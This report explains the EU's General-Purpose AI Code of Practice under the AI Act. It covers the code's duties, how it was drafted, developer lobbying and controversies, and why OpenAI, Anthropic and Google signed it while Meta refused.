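# Which AI developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refused, and what firms could delay

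## What the code is and what signing it changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It sets out how companies can comply with the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused.

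In the same period, companies and governments pressed the EU to postpone the AI Act, and in July 2026 it postponed part of it. Whether the firms could stop the law or only delay and weaken it depends partly on what signing the code changes. A company that refuses to sign still has every duty the AI Act gives it, but it loses a ready-made way to show the Commission that it has met them.

### The duties in the Act itself

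The duties fall on a model's provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU, and a model can be placed on the market through a programming interface as well as by download. The Commission explained how it interprets these terms in guidelines published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. A floating point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold is low enough that models with about a billion parameters typically reach it. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation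 takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Article 53 contains the duties of every provider. As the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* has it, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
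- give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders who have reserved their works against data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it trained the model on, following a template from the AI Office.

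Providers that release a model openly under a free licence, including its weights and architecture, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists these duties in *Article 55*, part of the annotated copy of the Act it hosts. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

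A model legally belongs to this upper group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models in existence. Because capability is hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it, and may argue in the notification that the model doesn't belong in the group. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the group.

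The 10^25 FLOP threshold measures the compute used in training, which is only a rough proxy for what a model can do and becomes a worse one over time. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter made this point in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, they urged the Commission to raise it or to make the presumption based on it easier to contest. A handful of the world's richest laboratories can absorb the code's commitments, but a much larger group of providers might find them harder to meet.

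### Why the Act needed a code

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and much in them depends on the meaning of terms like "adequate" and "state of the art". EU product law usually clarifies such terms through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by European standards bodies. A company that follows one has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume it complies. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the duties began. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expected standards only "in a few years".

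Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill the gap. Under its current text, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting and may invite providers to take part, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the process. The code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It was due by 2 May 2025, but the drafters finished more than two months late, which left providers about three weeks between the final text and the start of their duties.

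The same article allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. It could do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. Providers therefore had little to gain from blocking the code entirely, because mandatory rules would likely have replaced it.

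The fallback was not needed. Marcelin and Apraxine record that the AI Office and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises on the Act, published their assessments of the code's adequacy on 1 August 2025. The Commission and the Board both confirmed that the code was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Act lets companies rely only on an approved code, so this endorsement allowed them to rely on it.

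### What the three chapters contain

Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in the code. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and covers only models with systemic risk.

The Transparency chapter has the lightest requirements. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, lists its three measures: draw up documentation and keep it current, provide the relevant information, and ensure its quality, integrity and security. Providers fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, which puts the information that the AI Office and downstream companies may need in one place.

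The Copyright chapter has five measures, and the most contested concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from the internet. Signatories agree to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and to respect other suitable machine-readable signals. Rights holders objected that robots.txt was never meant for reserving copyright and gives them too few options, though Marcelin and Apraxine note that rights holders had not agreed on a single replacement. According to the industry association techUK, signatories must also name a contact point for rights holders' complaints, and providers of open-source models must warn users in the documentation against infringing uses.

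Safety and Security is the most demanding chapter, with ten commitments. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document explaining how the company manages systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to define tiers of risk, state and justify the criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the protections each tier would require. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions.

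Suppose a company learns on 1 March that a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. It must then confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying, so by 12 April if it notified on the last day, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming. It must also confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, so a company that confirmed on 12 April could release no earlier than 26 April. After release, it must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for instance after a serious incident.

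During development, signatories run light tests at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a given amount of computation or a widening of user access. Before release, they carry out a full assessment. They first identify systemic risks by working through a list of risk types and a fixed set of risks in an appendix that every signatory must examine. They analyse each risk using evidence from outside the model (research literature, incident databases, forecasts) and tests of the model itself. Then they decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the process, starting by identifying the risks again.

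The company decides whether a risk is acceptable using criteria it wrote itself. The chapter limits this freedom by requiring the company's framework to be state of the art and to be submitted to the AI Office. Independent external evaluations also inform the decision whether to proceed with a model, and the framework must separately state whether any other outsiders, including governments, have a say. Still, two signatories could in good faith set different limits for the same risk.

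Before a model goes on the market, its provider must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the report covers the model's characteristics, the risk assessment and the mitigations the company applied. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires the AI Office to license a model, so the provider does not need its approval before release. ALLAI also lists the dangers that the security measures must address, including unauthorised network access, theft of unreleased model parameters and insider threats.

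The code replaces the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. One applies when a provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories must keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, since logs may be lost by the time a company notices the harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins objected that the criteria for reporting remained unclear, which would give providers some latitude over when the deadlines start to run.

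The chapter also covers a company's internal organisation. Commitment 8 requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must back these roles with staff, money, information and computing power. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code was published, the European Commission released a study of how providers should interpret this commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that the measure defining the four roles most needed clarification.

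### Signatories and non-signatories compared

| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Article 53, and Article 55 for models with systemic risk | The same |
| Way of showing compliance | Follow the code's commitments | Devise "alternative adequate means" and argue to the Commission that they suffice |
| Presumption of conformity | No | No, unless it follows a harmonised standard once one exists |
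| August 2025 to August 2026 | AI Office treats incomplete implementation as good faith | No such assurance |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Full enforcement, including fines | The same |

Signing the code carries less legal weight than its supporters and critics sometimes implied. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirmed that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore find a signatory in breach of the Act, and a company can comply fully with the Act without signing the code.

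The advantages of signing are mostly practical. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (July 2025), the European Commission promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers. A signatory knows in advance what the AI Office will look for, while a non-signatory has to design and document its own method and persuade an authority that has already endorsed a different one. Under the Commission's guidelines, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign may face more requests for information. Signatories also have a say in how the code develops in practice through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works on applying the code consistently.

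The most concrete promise was a year of leniency. Until August 2026, the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet implemented all of them, and would work with them towards full compliance. The Commission had no power to fine any model provider during that year, signatory or not, so the promise eased signatories' dealings with the regulator but did not save them from any fines.

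Companies can also sign part of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Refusing to sign might once have carried a further risk. The 2024 version of Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act never defined the phrase. On one reading, it would have made the code the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. The digital omnibus deleted this power on the ground that codes with so little legal effect do not need such approval. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office judges a code inadequate, but it can no longer give an adequate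 code general validity.

### Timetable and fines

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025. Any provider placing a new model on the EU market from that date had to comply at once, although the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the safety chapter named as typical of the frontier when they finished their work. At the pace companies replace their models, much of what was on sale when the code appeared will have been superseded before the 2027 deadline.

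According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Providers can also be fined for failing to answer a request for information or answering it inaccurately. These powers apply to all providers, whether or not they signed the code.

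### Models and high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems are easy to confuse with the rules the code covers, but they are separate. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act explains that an AI system is a model plus further components, such as a user interface. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Systems for sensitive areas like hiring or policing are high-risk, and so are certain systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers need, among other things, a risk management system, logging, suitable training data and human oversight.

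If a firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of an OpenAI model, OpenAI must meet the duties of Article 53, and those of Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. The firm must meet the duties for high-risk systems. If OpenAI sold such a tool itself, it would have to meet both the model duties and the high-risk duties. The code helps only with the model duties.

The digital omnibus delayed the main high-risk duties, but not the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers to enforce them. The start of the high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The preamble cites the late arrival of harmonised standards and other guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities.

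Standards for general-purpose models were also missing, but the code, though late, had taken their place, and the Commission and the AI Board had endorsed it before the duties began. A company that wanted more time because it lacked instructions therefore had a much stronger case for a recruitment tool than for a large language model.

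## How the code was drafted and what developers changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. The experts shortened the text and weakened or removed several duties that developers disliked. Other contested duties survived, and a few came back in firmer form after the third draft. Leaked lobby papers show what some developers asked for but not why the experts agreed, and on some points the experts had already raised doubts in their first draft.

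### The drafting calendar

The AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), nearly 1,000 people attended, including model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics. The AI Office had chosen five chairs and eight vice-chairs to write the code, based on their expertise and independence. They could have no financial interest in the outcome.

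The drafters divided the work among four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt only with models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald led the one on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake led the one on company governance.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Structure |
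|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none | 12 commitments |

A public consultation before the first draft drew 427 written submissions. Participants sent 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters had little time to review them. They warned in the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not reached it yet, and that suggestions adopted in that draft were not guaranteed to stay in the final code.

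The third draft came three weeks later than planned. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced a final text for May, but the legal deadline of 2 May passed without one. No further public draft appeared before July, so there was no open round of comments on the last revisions, which cut the safety commitments from sixteen to ten.

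The pace favoured organisations with large staffs. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even participants who praised the process as inclusive found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

### Separate workshops for developers

Model providers could attend the plenary and the working groups like other participants, and they also had separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers are the code's main addressees under Article 56. Discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with all plenary participants.

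On 30 April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of how the drafting worked in practice. They drew on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers, including some that companies had sent to member-state governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* claims that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early on and used them to obtain a much weaker code.

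The reported list of invitees to the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also included some European developers, such as Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the working-group meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, but they could react with emojis.

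The investigators' sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, objecting that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but discussing the text with the people drafting it is a much stronger form of access than submitting a question that competes for votes with those of hundreds of other participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain noted that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise.

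The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered providers workshops "in addition to" the meetings open to everyone. In their statement in the second draft, the chairs openly listed the provider workshops alongside the surveys and the meetings with member states and the European Parliament, and said that they aimed for as much transparency as possible.

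By early summer the complaint had become more serious. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, who had just retired as a director and principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society alleged that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They did not name the companies. If they are right, some developers could comment on the final revisions while most participants had last seen the text in March.

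### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover. Wavestone was helping French firms adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

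According to the investigators' sources, the consultants prepared meetings, managed communications and reviewed or summarised written comments meant to inform the drafting. The summaries matter most, because someone who condenses hundreds of submissions can affect which points the drafters notice, but the investigators give no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

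In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that their complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera. The groups argued that the Commission should reject any contractor with a vested commercial interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they also said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

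They had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman examined the Commission's decision to have the asset manager BlackRock study how banking supervision should treat environmental and social factors. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had not checked carefully enough for a conflict of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*.

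The complaint about the code's consultants has no known outcome. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries about AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They covered the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the code. None was about the consultancies, so Anjinho may have closed that case by then or never opened one.

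### Outside evaluation of models

Companies that test their own models have an interest in the result, so the drafters wanted outsiders involved as well. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk, which the AI Office or a suitable third party might carry out. Independent experts might also review a company's safety framework and its report on the model. The drafters were unsure how far to go, and asked when outside assessment might be counterproductive and how to allow for an evaluation industry that was still immature.

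Industry objected to the version in the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, names no author but closely follows the developers' case. It argues that mandatory third-party risk assessments would expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that independent testing would be preferable. But Pulse Z reported that a coalition including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the drafters to make independent checks mandatory.

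The final chapter still requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. After release, companies must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model for further study.

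Developers who wanted outside checks to be optional did not succeed, but the requirement is narrower than the drafters had first considered. Evaluators must test the model but need not judge the company's whole risk management system, which is close to what the German lobby paper had proposed. The exception for failed searches addresses a concern that the drafters themselves had raised in November 2024.

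### Fundamental rights in the list of systemic risks

The list of systemic risks determines what a company must look for in every one of its most advanced models. The first draft contained six entries:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the automation of AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
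- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The draft said companies "may" also identify further risks, in areas such as privacy, surveillance and fundamental rights. The compulsory list therefore included discrimination from the start but left out most other harms to fundamental rights.

The second draft formalised the division by adding a separate category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved into it, according to papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft moved discrimination to this optional category, where a company had to examine a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

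In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to protest against the draft code. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their complaint that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said the negotiators never intended. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary. Civil society organisations also wrote to her, adding child sexual abuse material and privacy violations to the list of neglected risks.

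Both sides could cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which arguably excludes discrimination, since ordinary models can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and the preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that models can pose.

The final chapter keeps the substance of what Google and Microsoft had asked for, but gives the parliamentarians back a requirement to consider broader risks. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in its scope: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to the list, and the automation of AI research no longer has its own entry. But signatories must now also consider broader types of risk, including risks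 to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide whether their model poses a systemic risk of each type. They can still conclude that it does not.

### Copyright

Copyright was the most contested issue. A non-profit representative who followed the talks told the investigators that industry had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. In a document for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the code's "make or break" chapter.

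Data that developers acquire from third parties caused the greatest difficulty. The first draft required developers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting with a third party for a dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had handled authors' opt-outs. Google and Microsoft objected that the drafts' copyright duties would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their own compliance. The German lobby paper proposed limiting both due diligence and opt-outs to "reasonable efforts".

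In the third draft, due diligence on datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Corporate Europe Observatory found that a prohibition on uses of a model that infringe copyright was similarly weakened to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets. The Act's duty to have a copyright policy still applies to such data, but the code no longer specifies what checks companies should make before acquiring it.

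The developers fared worse on crawling. The duty to obey robots.txt was in the first draft and stayed in the final code. For other machine-readable opt-outs, the first draft required only "best efforts", but signatories to the final code promise to "identify and comply with" appropriate ones, as quoted by Marcelin and Apraxine. The first draft encouraged companies to name a contact point for rights holders, and the final chapter makes this compulsory. Signatories must also keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. The third draft required reasonable efforts against infringing output, whereas the final code requires signatories to install proportionate technical safeguards against it and forbid infringing uses in their terms.

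None of this satisfied the rights holders, who mainly wanted to know which works a developer had used. Nina George of the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, told the investigators that without a list of individual titles, authors could not file complaints or check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The first draft would have required signatories to publish how they complied with opt-outs, but the final chapter only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Signatories must still let rights holders find out which crawlers they use, which helps authors who want to block a crawler but does not help those whose books a developer has already copied.

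The writers also objected to the procedure. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she noted names from the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies. In a private complaint to Virkkunen, the council called the procedure rushed and "highly inappropriate". It repeated its criticism publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), which describes the process as favouring the AI industry.

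### Reporting and disclosure

The drafts required companies to report to the AI Office and to inform the public. In the first draft, the duty to report serious incidents also covered near-misses, but it repeated the Act's "without undue delay" and set no deadlines. The final chapter requires companies to report only actual serious incidents, but within fixed periods. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health. These periods resemble those the Act sets for high-risk AI systems.

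Developers won larger concessions on publication. Under the first draft, signatories would have published their safety frameworks and model reports, except for passages that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* called the transparency requirements excessive and complained that updating reports every six months would take essential staff away from their work. The final code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies must still update their reports to the AI Office every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The AI Office therefore still receives most of what the first draft called for, though much less of it becomes public.

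The dispute over energy disclosure lasted well beyond the drafting. The first draft's documentation table included energy consumption, and the German lobby paper objected to detailed disclosure of training infrastructure and its energy use. The final code appears to exempt providers in certain circumstances, although the Act requires them to keep this information up to date. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025, arguing that an exemption for missing data contradicts the law.

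The Commission said in its defence that it could only judge the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records this position and asks the Commission to justify it. If the Commission is right, a concession on one point can stay in the code even where it conflicts with the Act, because the only remedy would be to declare the entire code inadequate. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code by implementing act, but the digital omnibus removed that option in July 2026. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced that the inquiry had ended with encouragement to the Commission rather than an order.

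### How far the changes trace back to developers

The best evidence of developers' influence concerns discrimination, where two companies made a specific request in the same words and the drafters granted it in the next draft. The evidence on third-party datasets is nearly as strong, because the drafters adopted the "reasonable efforts" wording that industry had asked for and later dropped the measure. The evidence on the cuts to publication and energy reporting shows only that the final text moved in the direction industry wanted.

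Even in the stronger cases, some softening might have happened without the lobbying that followed the first draft. That draft already treated most fundamental-rights risks as optional and qualified due diligence as "reasonable", months before the companies commented on the second draft. The drafters also asked whether publishing safety reports might increase risks and how burdensome publication would be, and they had announced from the beginning that they could add, remove or modify measures. But they had read the first consultation submissions and held a workshop with providers before releasing the first draft, so even that draft may reflect some of what developers wanted.

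Groups other than developers also asked for less. BusinessEurope represents companies across the economy, many of which use AI models rather than develop them. The German lobby paper cited carmakers, banks and drug companies that adapt models for their own use. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The Commission also had its own reasons to give way. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Virkkunen promised that it would create no "extra burden".

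Only developers could apply pressure by withholding their signatures. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many big companies signed it, which strengthened the threat of refusal. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

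Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could have given the code general validity without the companies' signatures. They added that American courts might treat refusal to sign as negligence if a model later caused harm.

The final text suggests that developers' influence had limits. They could not remove outside evaluators or the duty to obey opt-outs. The copyright rules were stricter in several places than in the third draft, even though the last revision was the most exposed to private lobbying. Marcelin and Apraxine report that some large technology companies welcomed the final changes as improvements, while others still complained that the code went beyond the Act. Meta was among the dissatisfied companies and refused to sign.

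## Why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed

Most of the other large Western developers accepted the final text within three weeks of its publication. The legal advantages of signing best explain most of the signatures, though the companies said little about them in public and spoke instead of trust, safety and Europe's economic prospects. The leading laboratories also had less to change than other companies, because they already published their own safety frameworks and test results.

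### The first announcements

On 11 July 2025, a day after the code was published, most of the industry had not yet decided whether to sign. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* reported that Google and Meta wanted to study the text first. CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, complained that the code still imposed a disproportionate burden.

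An OpenAI spokesman said the company was examining the document, but OpenAI announced the same day that it intended to sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts it as the second leading developer to commit, after France's Mistral AI. Mistral is not known to have publicly explained its decision in detail. Though it signed, it also supported delaying the timetable.

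OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign only if the AI Board approved the code in its current version. This condition protected OpenAI against late changes to the text. OpenAI gave up nothing by setting it, because providers can rely only on an approved code.

Much of OpenAI's statement is about investment. The company complained that Europe had too often focused on regulation. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. It also asked the EU to assess how its rules affect the adoption of AI and the supply of energy and training data, and to offer the long-term certainty that investors in infrastructure need. The point about training data is the closest OpenAI came to mentioning copyright.

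On the same day, OpenAI launched the European part of "OpenAI for Countries", its programme for working with governments on data centres, education and start-up funding. It had already applied to join consortiums for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Signing the code helped OpenAI present itself as a partner to governments whose business it wanted.

Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its statement was the most favourable of the group. Anthropic had already argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and it said the code made this a baseline. It also said the safety frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.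 Like OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's did not mention copyright.

Anthropic wanted flexibility in return. It had revised its policy several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers its security standard had to cover, and it pointed out that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks named in the code. It wanted common evaluation standards to be developed by bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The code requires signatories' frameworks to be state of the art, so if the AI Office accepted the Forum's standards as a guide to what that means, the companies would be helping to define their own obligations.

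### Google's objections

Google waited until 30 July, three days before the duties began. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes that it signed the whole code, but Google published its objections along with the decision. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google acknowledged that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first had. It argued that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034, and that this depended on prompt and widespread deployment. It warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment".

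Google gave no examples, but the code and the company's earlier lobbying suggest what it may have meant. On copyright, EU law generally allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. The code adds practical duties that this rule does not spell out, such as the contact point for complaints and the safeguards against infringing output. Google's earlier complaint about the burden of proof may also explain the objection.

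Google's complaint about approvals is harder to interpret, because providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Google probably meant delays in its own release process, such as the two-week wait after confirming a safety framework and the search for outside evaluators. Companies can do much of this work during development, but delays matter to a company that releases new models every few months.

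Signatories must show the AI Office their frameworks and model reports, which may contain trade secrets, even if little of this becomes public. But refusing to sign would not have kept Google's information private, and a company that stays out could easily end up disclosing more. The European Commission's FAQ on signing says that a provider outside the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. The AI Office may also ask such a provider for access to its models more often, throughout the models' life.

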